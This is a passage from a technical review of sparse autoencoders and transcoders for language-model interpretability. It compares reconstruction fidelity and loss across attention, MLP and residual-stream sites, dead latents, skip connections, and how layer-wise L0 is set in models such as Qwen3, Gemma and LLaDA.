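In the 4B model, reconstruction as measured by FVE was high for both attention outputs and the residual stream, and notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers. The middle-layer MLP SAEs nevertheless preserved the model's performance better than the attention SAEs did. In the 1.7B model, FVE was substantial at all three sites, except that the attention SAEs with 65,000 latents did relatively badly at layer 2, at both values of L0.

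He and colleagues suggest that the sites rank this way because the residual stream and the MLP outputs encode meaning and factual knowledge more directly, while attention outputs depend more on relations between tokens. Those relations may be spread over many parts of the representation, so an error in them could do more damage.

This is possible, but He and colleagues did not test it. The residual stream contains the attention outputs of all the layers so far, so if errors in relational information are especially harmful, they should also be harmful in a residual-stream SAE, unless it reconstructs that information better than an attention SAE does. The explanation also does not account for scale, which would normally make an error in one attention output much smaller than an error in the stream.

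The wider attention SAEs also preserved performance less consistently than the narrower ones at the same L0. He and colleagues suggest that a larger dictionary splits a stable feature into several narrower, less consistent latents, or lets a specific latent activate in place of a more general one on some inputs. This is also a conjecture, and while it might explain why extra width helped less at this site, it does not explain why the narrower attention SAEs also ranked below those at the other two sites.

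### Whether the results conflict

The disagreement may come from the metric. He and colleagues call it "delta LM loss", Lieberum and colleagues' name for the rise in loss, but describe it as how much of the model's original performance can be recovered after splicing. They give no formula, so the paper alone doesn't show which quantity they computed. They promised to release the code and weights in the months after publication.

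The paper's wording suggests a metric closer to loss recovered than to delta loss. It says that residual-stream and MLP SAEs in the first two layers recover most of the original performance, which implies a proportion, whereas delta loss is a difference between two losses.

If the Qwen3 ranking is based on loss recovered, it is unsurprising. In Pythia-2.8B, the attention SAE had the lowest loss recovered at four of the five layers, even though the residual-stream SAE had the highest delta loss at all five. The Qwen3 and Gemma results would then refer to different quantities, and both could be right.

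If He and colleagues did measure delta loss, the conflict is real. Attention SAEs would raise the loss by more than residual-stream SAEs in Qwen3, which is the opposite of the pattern in Gemma 2, Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-2.8B. Three differences in the setup might explain it, but none does so convincingly:

- **The attention tap.** He and colleagues take the attention output after W_O, while Gemma Scope takes it before. An SAE trained after W_O minimises an error closer to the one that reaches the stream, so this should help the attention SAEs if it makes any difference. *Llama Scope* describes its site as the output of each attention layer, which suggests a tap after W_O as well, and its attention SAEs had the lowest delta losses of the three sites.
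- **The scale of the activations.** He and colleagues use the same sparsity coefficient at every site and do not mention rescaling the activations before training. They also use a bandwidth of 0.001, which Lieberum and colleagues had chosen for rescaled activations. If attention outputs were much smaller than the other activations, their SAEs might have trained badly. But bad training should have lowered their FVE, which was high in the 4B model.
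- **The MLP site.** The paper mostly calls this site "MLP outputs" but once calls it the "post-MLP residual". If the second name were correct, the MLP SAEs might really be residual-stream SAEs, and it would be no surprise that the two sites have similar curves across layers. The lower FVE of the MLP SAEs in the middle of the 4B model makes this unlikely, since two sets of SAEs trained in the same way on the same vectors should have similar scores. And even if the second name were correct, it would not explain why attention outputs rank last.

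The metric is therefore more likely to be loss recovered, though the paper's name for it suggests otherwise. This would also explain why MLP SAEs could look about as good as residual-stream SAEs in Qwen3, since the two kinds of SAE had almost the same loss recovered in Pythia-2.8B at layer 20 despite very different delta losses.

### An experiment that would decide it

One set of splicing runs on Qwen3-1.7B would settle the question. For each layer, an evaluator would take the three SAEs with the same width and L0 and, on the same held-out text, measure the clean loss, the loss with each SAE spliced in, and the loss with each site set to zero. Delta loss and loss recovered can both be calculated from these measurements.

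If attention SAEs in Qwen3 have the lowest delta loss as well as the lowest loss recovered, the Qwen3 and Gemma 2 results do not conflict. If they have the highest delta loss, the Gemma 2 ranking does not hold in Qwen3, and scale is not the main influence there.

The same runs could test the scale argument with one more condition. At each token, the evaluator would shrink the residual-stream SAE's error vector to the length of the MLP SAE's error and add the shortened vector to the clean stream. In the illustration above, this means multiplying it by about 0.14. If only scale matters, the loss should rise by about as much as it does with the MLP SAE. If it rises by less, the MLP SAE's errors do more damage for their length, and if it rises by more, the residual-stream SAE's errors do. The existing Gemma Scope SAEs would be enough to run this second test on Gemma 2.

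## What is particular to attention outputs and MLP outputs

An attention layer's output is a sum of contributions from separate heads, so researchers can train an SAE on these contributions before or after the layer adds them together. An MLP's output is a nonlinear function of a single vector, so a sparse network can reconstruct the output from itself, as an SAE does, or predict it from the MLP's input, as a transcoder does. These choices affect both what the latents can explain and how accurately they reconstruct activations.

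### Attention SAEs before and after W_O

Let **z**_j be the output vector of head *j*. In the joined vector before W_O, each head has its own block of coordinates. W_O maps each block to the residual stream and adds up the results:

attention output = W₁**z**₁ + W₂**z**₂ + … + W_H**z**_H

W_j is the part of W_O that applies to head *j*, and H is the number of heads.

Suppose two heads each output one coordinate, and W_O adds them along the same direction. The concatenated outputs (3, 1) and (1, 3) then both become 4. An SAE before W_O can have a separate latent for each head, but an SAE after W_O gets the same input in both cases, so its latents can't show which head was more active. Less information is lost when the heads write in different directions.

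Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs before W_O for this reason. They used one SAE for the whole layer instead of one per head, because a feature may be spread over several heads. They expected the same features on either side of W_O, since it is a linear map. But W_O changes how much each direction counts towards the squared error, so an SAE trained before it may use latents for variation that W_O almost removes.

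Training before W_O makes it possible to attribute a latent to heads from its weights alone. The decoder direction **d**_i of latent *i* consists of one slice per head, and head *k*'s share of the latent is

share of head *k* = ‖**d**_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖**d**_i,j‖

For example, if a latent has slices of length 0.8 and 0.6, the two heads have shares of 57% and 43%. Kissane and colleagues call this a proxy, and one of its weaknesses is that it ignores W_O. If W_O shrinks the first slice to a tenth of its length and leaves the second unchanged, the first head's share of what reaches the stream falls to 12%.

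They also attribute a latent's value on a particular text. Before the ReLU, and leaving out bias terms, that value is a sum over heads:

**w**_i · **z** = **w**_i,1 · **z**₁ + … + **w**_i,H · **z**_H

Here **w**_i is the latent's row in the encoder matrix and **z** is the joined vector. With the attention weights held fixed, each **z**_j is a sum over tokens, so the same calculation shows which earlier tokens activated the latent. This method can also work after W_O if the researcher records each head's contribution to the sum, but the decoder directions of an SAE after W_O are not divided into slices.

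### What the first attention SAEs found

Kissane and colleagues made an early systematic study of attention-output SAEs. They covered all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, one layer of Gemma-2B (from Google's first generation of Gemma models) and one layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer research model. They also looked at 30 randomly chosen live latents from each SAE and judged how many were interpretable. A selection of the results:

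| Model | Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Latents judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small | 4 | 15 | 88% | 97% |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 small | 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| GELU-2L | 1 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B | 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Across GPT-2 small, 80% of the sampled latents were interpretable. The percentages for single layers are rough, because a sample of 30 latents gives a standard error of about seven points. The Gemma-2B SAE used more than four times as many latents per token as any of the others and still had the lowest loss recovered. This might mean attention outputs are harder to reconstruct in larger models, but a single SAE is weak evidence.

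Many of the latents depended on earlier text, as expected in an attention layer. One in GELU-2L fired when a token that had earlier come before "board" appeared again, as in "blackboard … black", where "board" is a likely continuation. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 cases where this pattern occurred but the latent did not fire. They checked all 68 by hand and concluded that "board" was never the right prediction, often because a different repetition was more likely.

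"Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders" estimates that at least 90% of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads have several unrelated roles. The estimate comes from inspecting, for each head, the ten latents with the largest share of their decoder weights attributed to that head. Knowing which head produced an output is therefore rarely enough to interpret it.

### Low-dimensional attention outputs

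Attention outputs after W_O vary in fewer directions than the size of the vector suggests. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* with the effective rank, which counts directions according to how evenly the variation is spread over them. If σ_k is the standard deviation of the activations along the *k*-th principal direction, and *p*_k is σ_k divided by the sum of all the standard deviations, then

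effective rank = exp(−Σ *p*_k ln *p*_k)

Four directions with equal standard deviations have an effective rank of 4. If the standard deviations are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is 2.56.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, attention outputs had an effective rank of about 2,500, roughly 60% of the 4,096 dimensions, while MLP outputs and the residual stream were close to 90%. Wang and colleagues also projected the activations onto their leading directions and spliced the result into the model. Attention outputs needed 39.1% of the directions to recover 99% of the loss relative to zero ablation, MLP outputs needed 95.3%, and the residual stream needed 96.9%. Ablating one attention layer usually does much less damage than ablating the residual stream, so a 1% shortfall is a smaller rise in loss for attention outputs. They therefore probably met a stricter standard with fewer directions.

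Wang and colleagues describe attention outputs as consistently the lowest in rank, but two of the additional results in their appendix are exceptions. These are effective ranks in middle layers:

| Model and text | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, mostly English text | 515 | 703 | 656 |
| Pythia-2.8B, mostly English text | 1,670 | 2,252 | 2,327 |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 2,356 | 3,558 | 3,140 |
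| Qwen3-8B, code from GitHub | 2,410 | 3,495 | 2,000 |
| Qwen3-4B, mostly English text | 1,122 | 1,485 | 990 |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. A dominant direction like the one in Qwen-2.5-7B could explain this, because effective rank falls when the standard deviation along one direction is much larger than the rest. Attention and MLP outputs rank in the same order in every row.

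The output projection W_O causes part of the low rank of attention outputs. Among the directions with the most variance, the spread of variance mainly follows that of the concatenated head outputs, but W_O accounts for most of the drop in variance among the weakest directions. The conference abstract of *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* attributes the low rank to overlap between the directions in which different heads write. SAEs trained on activations before W_O, such as Gemma Scope's attention SAEs, therefore work with less compressed vectors.

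### How low rank can produce dead latents

Wang and colleagues count a latent as dead if it does not fire on any of 10 million tokens. Training usually starts with latents pointing in random directions, and when the activations are low-rank, part of each direction is useless because it lies outside the subspace they occupy.

Suppose a TopK SAE allows one active latent, and the third coordinate of every activation is zero, so all activations lie in a plane. One latent still has its random starting direction, (0.6, 0, 0.8), while training has already rotated a second to (1, 0, 0). On the activation (5, 0, 0), their values are 3 and 5, so only the second latent fires, and the reconstruction error changes only its weights. If the first latent never has the highest value, it never gets a gradient that would rotate it into the plane.

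This is a plausible mechanism, but Wang and colleagues say that they found a correlation and did not establish the cause. In the Llama Scope SAEs, the sites with low effective rank were the attention outputs at every layer and the MLP outputs at the last two, and these were also the sites with many dead latents. The team then trained TopK SAEs of its own on Llama-3.1-8B. With 32,768 latents each, the share of dead latents was:

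| Layer and site | Effective rank | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 75.7% | 57.0% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 54.7% | 25.6% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 8.0% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 56.7% | 39.0% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

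At layer 15 with an L0 of 32, the attention SAE has only about 6,600 working latents. The number of working latents grows more slowly than the width, because the share of dead latents rises from 69% at 16,384 latents to 87% at 65,536.

Factors other than effective rank also affect how many latents die. The residual stream has nearly the same rank at layers 15 and 23, but at an L0 of 32 its SAEs have 45.7% dead latents at one layer and 0.3% at the other. At an L0 of 128, the attention SAE at layer 23 has more dead latents than the one at layer 15, even though the layer 23 activations have a higher rank. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) identifies extreme activations as another cause and finds that their geometric effect is already visible before training starts. With identical settings, its SAEs had almost no dead latents on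 GPT-2 and 72% on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts protein structures.

### Starting the latents in the active subspace

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose Active Subspace Initialization, which chooses better starting directions. They find the principal directions of the activations, keep the leading ones (768 of 4,096 in most experiments), project the random decoder directions onto them, and copy the result into the encoder. Training then proceeds as usual.

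They compared it with ordinary TopK training and with the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, which trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. For the attention output at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B, with an L0 of 50, the averages over three runs were:

| Training method | Dead latents out of 32,768 | Normalised squared error | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16,144 | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
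| TopK with auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| TopK with Active Subspace Initialization | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

The new initialization revived nearly half the dictionary but reduced the squared error by only 5% and the delta loss by 6%. Ordinary TopK training with an L0 of 60 instead of 50 had a lower squared error, 0.311, despite more than 12,000 dead latents. Dead latents waste a lot of computation, but at this width they explain little of the remaining error. The new initialization helped more at lower L0, where more latents die.

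Starting in a random subspace of the same size made every metric worse, so the choice of directions matters. The method made little difference in the residual stream, where dead latents were already less common. It also didn't noticeably change the quality of the latents. In a blinded rating, 31 of 50 latents showed a clear pattern with at most two exceptions, compared with 30 of 50 after ordinary training.

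With a million latents, Wang and colleagues had to combine the new starting directions with a change of optimiser to SparseAdam, which updates a latent's weights and momentum only when the latent has a gradient. Together the two changes reduced the share of dead latents from 87% to under 1%.

The remedy fails for SAEs that start with a high L0 and lower it during training, because the latents drift out of the subspace while many are active. This is a serious restriction, since Llama Scope trained its SAEs that way. Wang and colleagues suggest training on the leading principal directions alone until L0 reaches its target, then continuing in the full space.

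### SAEs and transcoders for MLPs

An SAE on an MLP's output describes that output but not how the MLP computed it. This is an obstacle for circuit analysis, which traces how earlier latents cause later ones. The tool that Kissane and colleagues built for GPT-2 small can trace connections from one attention layer to another but not through the MLPs, because they are nonlinear.

A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to trace. It minimises

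‖MLP(**x**) − **ŷ**(**x**)‖²

where **x** is the MLP's input and **ŷ**(**x**) is a prediction built from a few active latents. As McDougall and colleagues explain, the direct connections between transcoder latents in different layers become linear when attention patterns are held fixed.

In return, the transcoder has a harder task than an SAE, and only one thresholded layer to do it with. Even so, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 2 2B, where transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs with the same L0. They list four possible reasons:

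- **The model.** Transcoders may not scale as well as SAEs to larger or more modern models. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, which multiply pairs of quantities computed from the input, and GPT-2 small does not.
- **The activation function.** JumpReLU may improve SAEs more than it improves transcoders.
- **Mistakes.** There may be errors in their own transcoder code or in the SAE code of the earlier study.
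- **Other training details.** Dunefsky and colleagues used a low learning rate and no technique against dead latents, so their SAEs may have been a weaker baseline.

Gating could matter, for example, if an MLP multiplies two input quantities, *a* and *b*, and writes the product in a fixed direction. An SAE on the output needs only one latent, with the value *ab*. A transcoder latent can only be a thresholded linear function of *a* and *b*, such as *a* + *b* − 1, which equals *ab* whenever either quantity is 1 but gives 3 instead of 4 when both are 2. The transcoder needs more latents to approximate the product over a wider range.

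Initialization may also have handicapped the transcoders. For SAEs, Lieberum and colleagues start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which helps prevent dead latents. They did not do this for transcoders, whose inputs and outputs belong to different spaces. They do not report dead latents for either, so this explanation is only a guess.

### Skip connections

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) adds a linear path from the input directly to the output. The resulting design, called a skip transcoder, computes

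**ŷ**(**x**) = W₂ TopK(W₁**x** + **b**₁) + W_skip **x** + **b**₂

W₂ and W_skip start at zero and **b**₂ starts at the mean MLP output, so before training the network predicts the mean for every token. In the paper's experiments, the linear path improved the approximation of the MLP without lowering interpretability scores.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) summarises the same results and adds that plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs, a problem the skip connection fixed. Both kinds of transcoder had more interpretable latents than SAEs on average. The comparison used Pythia-160M, which has no gated MLPs, and TopK for every network, so gating and JumpReLU can't be the only reasons a transcoder falls behind. However, these results are for squared error, while those for Gemma 2 are for delta loss.

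The skip connection helps because part of what an MLP does is close to linear. Suppose an MLP halved its input. A plain transcoder would need active latents on most tokens to reproduce this, but a skip transcoder could set W_skip to half the identity matrix and reach an FVU of zero at an L0 of zero, with latents that explain nothing. L0 doesn't count the skip connection, so some of the improvement at a given L0 comes from moving computation from the latents to a dense matrix that researchers also have to interpret.

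For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained transcoders with and without skip connections. Skip connections lowered FVU at a given L0, both in ordinary transcoders and in versions that span several layers. They also made circuits more compact. On one prompt beginning "The National Data Authority", Gemma 3 1B's circuit needed fewer latents to account for a given share of the total influence on the prediction.

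The paper compares transcoders only with each other and only on FVU, so these results don't show whether skip transcoders match MLP-output SAEs on delta loss. The released networks could be used to test this, because they include both kinds of transcoder at every layer, with the same widths and target L0s as the MLP SAEs.

### Errors along the text

In Gemma 2 9B, the error of attention SAEs rises over roughly the first 100 tokens, while the error of MLP SAEs peaks near the tenth token. Lieberum and colleagues found similar curves for other layers, widths and sparsity levels.

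The latents that Kissane and colleagues describe fit the conjecture that attention is most useful when a lot of text comes before the current token. For example, a latent that detects a repeated word can't fire until a word has been repeated, so an attention SAE has fewer kinds of content to reconstruct at the start of a text.

The rise in error could also have a simpler explanation, because the curves show squared error rather than FVU at each position. If attention outputs vary more later in a text, squared error will rise even if the SAE explains the same share of the variance throughout. Dividing the error at each position by the variance at that position would distinguish the two explanations.

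In either case, early tokens affect average scores much more in short sequences. The first 100 tokens make up about 10% of each sequence in the Gemma Scope evaluations, but 78% in SAEBench.

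## How the trade-off changes from layer to layer

SAEs with the same width and L0 can differ a lot in fidelity across the layers of one model. The first layers are usually among the easiest to reconstruct. The hardest layers vary with the model and the metric. They are early in Qwen3-1.7B, in the middle for the MLP outputs of Qwen3-4B, and late in the diffusion model LLaDA.

### Qwen3

He and colleagues evaluated SAEs for all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, with widths of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents and target L0s of 80 and 160. The residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserved most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1. They did much worse in layers 2 to 4, then improved gradually from layer 5 to layer 27.

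He et al. argue that this pattern reflects stages in the model's computation, because it appears at both sites. But the sites are not independent. Each MLP output is a large part of the residual stream in the first few layers, so a vector that is hard to reconstruct at one site will probably make the other harder to reconstruct too. The metric, which is probably loss recovered, also depends on how much damage ablation does at each layer. For MLP outputs, part of the dip could come from ablation doing less damage in layers 2 to 4. This is less likely for the residual stream, where ablation usually does severe damage at every layer.

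He and colleagues suggest that the attention SAEs with 65,000 latents had a low FVE at layer 2 because attention patterns are less stable this early in the model, so a larger dictionary splits features instead of reconstructing better. However, a wide SAE could always match a narrow one by copying its latents and never using the rest, so if it does worse at the same L0, training has failed to find that solution. Dead latents are one possible reason, since they are common in SAEs trained on attention outputs after W_O, but He and colleagues don't report how many these SAEs had.

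Averaged over layers, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed FVE but generally improved the model's performance with the SAE spliced in. Massive activations could explain why FVE changed so little, because an SAE can reconstruct them well at any L0. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports that activations with extremely large norms were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. He et al. do not mention removing such activations. If they kept them, FVE may differ less between layers than the reconstruction quality of ordinary tokens does.

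He and colleagues suggest that the middle-layer MLP SAEs in Qwen3-4B (16,000 latents, target L0 of 80) have low FVE because these layers may encode more complex and entangled features. They report only one L0 for this model, so the results don't show whether more active latents would close the gap.

### Gemma, Pythia and Qwen3-8B

Lieberum and colleagues plotted full sparsity-fidelity curves for layers spaced roughly evenly through Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at all three sites. They describe performance as consistent and smoothly varying throughout both models. This seems to conflict with the sudden drop in Qwen3-1.7B, but a drop only three layers wide could fall between the plotted layers.

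*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that encourages each output latent to depend on few input latents. These SAEs generally performed worse in intermediate layers than in early or late ones.

Some figures from earlier sections can also be compared by depth. The first three rows below use measurements by Delisle and Tan, and the last uses the losses that Rajamanoharan and colleagues published with their Gated SAE paper. All are for residual-stream SAEs.

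| Model | Width | L0 | Metric | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 16k | 58–62 | Content FVU | 0.13 (layer 7) | 0.27 (layer 13) | 0.27 (layer 22) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16k | 114–127 | Content FVU | 0.24 (layer 9) | 0.28 (layer 21) | 0.26 (layer 35) |
| Qwen3-8B | 64k | 50 | FVU without extreme tokens | 0.24 (layer 7) | 0.33 (layer 18) | not measured |
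| Pythia-2.8B | 49k | 17–28 | Delta loss | 0.15 (layer 4) | 0.96 (layer 16) | 1.27 (layer 28) |

The early layer has the best score in every row, but the margin varies. Content FVU doubles between layers 7 and 13 of Gemma 3 1B but changes by less than a fifth across the three layers of Gemma 2 9B. The increase in Pythia-2.8B is the largest but also the least reliable, because many latents in the deeper SAEs never fired.

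### Loss in a diffusion language model

Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a sequence of masked positions and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each one. It doesn't predict a next token, so delta loss needs a different definition.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, used the loss that these models minimise in training:

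1. Choose a mask rate *t* at random between 0 and 1, and mask each token with probability *t*.
2. Have the model predict the original token at every masked position.
3. Add up −ln *p* over those positions, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the original token.
4. Divide the sum by *t*, and average the result over many texts and mask rates.

As a formula,

loss = E[(1/*t*) Σ −ln *p*ᵢ]

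where the sum runs over the masked positions *i*. Dividing by *t* compensates for the fact that a low mask rate leaves fewer tokens to predict.

Suppose a text has four tokens, *t* is 0.5, and two tokens are masked. If the model gives the original tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 2.30)/0.5, or 5.99. An SAE that changes the probabilities to 0.4 and 0.12 raises the loss to 6.07, so the delta loss is 0.08. One prediction gets worse and the other gets better, so the two changes partly cancel, as they can in an ordinary language model.

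Both runs must use the same texts, mask rates and masked positions, just as both runs of a next-token evaluation use the same text. The formula sums over a sequence, whereas next-token loss is averaged over tokens, so a delta loss calculated exactly this way is not on the same scale as one for Gemma or Pythia.

### Results for Dream and LLaDA

Wang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 latents on the residual streams of two diffusion language models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. They trained SAEs with six values of L0 at each of six layers per model, ranging from layer 1 to 27 in Dream and from layer 1 to 30 in LLaDA. They trained one set of SAEs only on masked positions and another only on unmasked ones. For comparison, they trained SAEs on two ordinary language models, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B.

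In LLaDA, explained variance rose steadily with L0 at every layer. Shallow and middle layers reached high explained variance at a moderate L0, while deeper layers typically needed a larger L0 to match it. Very sparse SAEs also changed the loss more in deeper layers. Dream showed the same pattern.

The explained variance score does not subtract the mean activation, so part of this trend could come from relatively larger means in the shallow layers.

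In shallow layers, SAEs with a low L0 had a negative delta loss, meaning the model filled in the masked tokens better with the SAE than without it. As L0 rose, the delta loss moved back towards zero. This effect was much weaker or absent in the ordinary language models.

Choosing SAEs by lowest delta loss would therefore favour the sparsest ones in these layers, even though they reconstruct the activations worst. The KL divergence at masked positions would be a better criterion.

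Wang and colleagues also inserted SAEs into the instruction-tuned version of Dream. At layers 1 to 23, SAEs trained on the base model did almost as well as SAEs trained on the tuned model. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base-model SAE raised the loss much more, both on masked text and on the tuned model's own responses. Testing only a middle layer would not have revealed this, so it is risky to assume that an SAE that transfers at one depth will transfer at every depth.

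### Possible causes

Four things could explain the differences between layers: early activations are mostly about the current token, norms grow with depth, errors in early layers pass through more of the model, and layers at different depths compute different things. Experiments have ruled out most of the effect of norms in some models, but the other three explanations are largely untested.

The residual stream starts as an encoding of the current token, and the first few blocks add little context to it. If the activation depended only on the token, an SAE with one latent for each vocabulary token could reconstruct it with a single active latent. The embedding SAE for Pythia-70M comes close, explaining 96% of the variance with an L0 of 3. As later blocks add information about syntax, topic and earlier words, a good reconstruction should need more active latents.

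This would explain why the first layers are easy, but not why fidelity improves again after layer 4 in Qwen3-1.7B. A simple test is to replace each activation with its token's average activation and calculate the FVU at every layer. If token identity matters, this FVU should be low in early layers and rise with depth at about the same rate as the SAE's FVU.

Each block adds to the residual stream, so the stream's norm usually grows with depth. With a fixed λ and no rescaling, SAEs trained on deeper layers would have a higher L0 and a lower FVU, but only as a side effect of the training settings.

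Gemma Scope rescales the activations, which prevents the sparsity penalty from becoming weaker in deeper layers. Wang and colleagues found that deeper layers needed more active latents, but a weaker penalty can't be the reason because they used TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. A weaker penalty could have contributed in Qwen3 if He and colleagues did not rescale the activations, although their target L0 should have limited the effect on sparsity.

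Each attention layer and MLP takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as its input, so an error's effect depends mostly on its size relative to the activation. Errors are therefore not necessarily more harmful in layers where activations have larger norms.

An error at layer 2 of a 28-layer model passes through 25 more blocks, while an error at the last layer goes almost directly to the output. If each block amplified errors, early SAEs would do more damage than late ones with the same FVU. The gradual improvement from layer 5 to layer 27 in Qwen3-1.7B fits this prediction, but the good results at layers 0 and 1 do not. In LLaDA and Pythia-2.8B, the damage increased with depth.

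Later blocks can also reduce an error, so an error at an early layer has more chances to shrink. To separate these effects from SAE quality, an evaluator could add covariance-matched errors like Lee and Heimersheim's to each layer, at the same relative size, and measure the KL divergence.

**Changes in what layers compute.** He and colleagues propose that the first layers of Qwen3 represent simple local features, that layers 2 to 4 are a transition in which features mix more strongly, and that deeper layers have more stable representations suited to the task. They cite work on what different layers do but did not test this explanation with their SAEs. The explanation could also fit almost any curve unless someone measures the mixing separately from the SAE's error.

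The nonlinear error that Engels and colleagues found in Gemma 2 gives this explanation some indirect support. Making the SAEs wider did not reduce this error in the middle layers, so those layers may contain something that SAEs of any width represent poorly. The result for instruction-tuned Dream also suggests that its last layers hold different content from the other layers. However, that result concerns the effect of tuning, and a layer can change during tuning without being hard to reconstruct.

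These explanations are compatible. For example, the first layers could be easy for sparse autoencoders because their activations are token-like, while errors in the last layers could be harder to correct because few blocks remain.

### One L0 for every layer

Whatever their cause, these differences create a problem for large SAE releases, which often use one L0 throughout a model. *Qwen-Scope* provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven models, which have between 24 and 64 layers. All the SAEs use TopK, with either 50 or 100 active latents per token. Those for the five dense models are 16 times as wide as the activations. The two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights on each token, have some SAEs with 32,000 latents and an L0 of 50, and others with 128,000 latents and an L0 of 100. Comparing these two sets would therefore mix the effects of width and L0.

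According to the account of training, almost all the SAEs ended up with a negligible number of dead latents, but it gives no fidelity scores for individual layers. In the Qwen3-8B row of the table above, fidelity differs between two of these layers at the same L0, although Delisle and Tan may have used different cutoffs for extreme tokens at the two layers.

Differences in reconstruction error between layers matter when a researcher follows a concept through the model. If a latent for the concept is active at layer 7 and nothing similar is active at layer 18, the model may have stopped representing the concept, or the concept may be in the part of the activation that the layer 18 SAE failed to reconstruct. That part is larger at layer 18 than at layer 7.

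In some releases, L0 varies within a range. The model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* describes SAEs with "small" L0s of 10 to 20, "medium" ones of 30 to 60 and "large" ones of 60 to 150. Two SAEs with the same label can therefore differ in L0 by a factor of two or more, so anyone who compares layers should use the exact value in each SAE's configuration file.

### Dividing a fixed total between three layers

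Suppose a researcher wants to analyse three layers together and can afford 210 active latents per token in total. The FVU at each layer follows the curve

FVU = *c*/(*c* + L0)

where *c* is the number of active latents needed to explain half the variance. Let *c* be 5 for layer A, 20 for layer B and 80 for layer C, so layer A is the easiest to reconstruct. These curves are invented, but they have the right general shape: FVU is 1 with no active latents, and each additional latent helps less than the one before.

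There are several reasonable ways to divide the 210 latents:

| Method | L0 at A, B, C | FVU at A | FVU at B | FVU at C | Average FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same L0 | 70, 70, 70 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Same FVU | 10, 40, 160 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Lowest average FVU | 40, 70, 100 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

When every layer has the same L0, layer C has eight times the FVU of layer A. Equalizing the FVUs requires giving layer C 160 of the 210 latents, which raises the average FVU because layer A loses latents that were greatly reducing its error.

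Average FVU is lowest when one more active latent would reduce FVU by the same amount at every layer. On these curves, that reduction is about *c*/(*c* + L0)². At an L0 of 70, it is 0.0009 for layer A and 0.0036 for layer C, so moving a latent from A to C lowers the total. The reductions are about equal, at 0.0025, when the L0s of layers A, B and C are 40, 70 and 100.

JumpReLU SAEs can reach this division automatically, because training should stop adding latents once another one would reduce the squared error by less than λ. If the activations at each layer have a variance of 1, squared error equals FVU, and setting λ to about 0.0025 at every layer gives L0s of 40, 70 and 100. The rescaling in Gemma Scope nearly meets this condition, although it also counts the mean activation. SAEs from different layers with the same λ may therefore be better for a joint analysis than SAEs with the same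 L0.

Minimizing average FVU makes sense only if errors at every layer matter equally. Suppose that a given FVU raises the model's loss 16 times as much at layer A, and four times as much at layer B, as it does at layer C. The best division is then 100 latents for A, 85 for B and 25 for C, so the layer that is easiest to reconstruct gets the most. The division with the lowest average FVU would increase the loss by about 25% more than giving each layer 70 latents would.

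A researcher choosing L0s for a real model would therefore need a curve of delta loss or KL divergence against L0 for each layer, because FVU curves alone could rank the layers in the wrong order. Even the delta loss or KL curves would describe the damage from only one SAE at a time. When several SAEs are in place, errors from earlier layers change the activations that later SAEs receive.

### Layer-specific settings in practice

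Some researchers vary SAE settings with depth, though not always L0. *GPT and Prejudice* (2025) describes SAEs for an eight-layer model whose activations have 896 dimensions. The SAEs have 2,688 latents in the first two layers, 3,584 in the next three and 4,480 in the last three, on the grounds that deeper layers contain more features and more abstract ones. All eight use 50 active latents per token. The wider SAEs have more directions to choose from but still describe each token with 50, so fidelity may remain lower in deeper layers if each token there involves more features.

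*Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, a pseudonymous release without peer review, provides SAEs with 49,152 latents each for every layer of the residual stream in a Gemma 4 model. A controller adjusts the training settings for each layer automatically, so they don't have to be tuned by hand, but someone still has to choose the controller's target. If the target is the same L0 at every layer, fidelity will still differ between layers.

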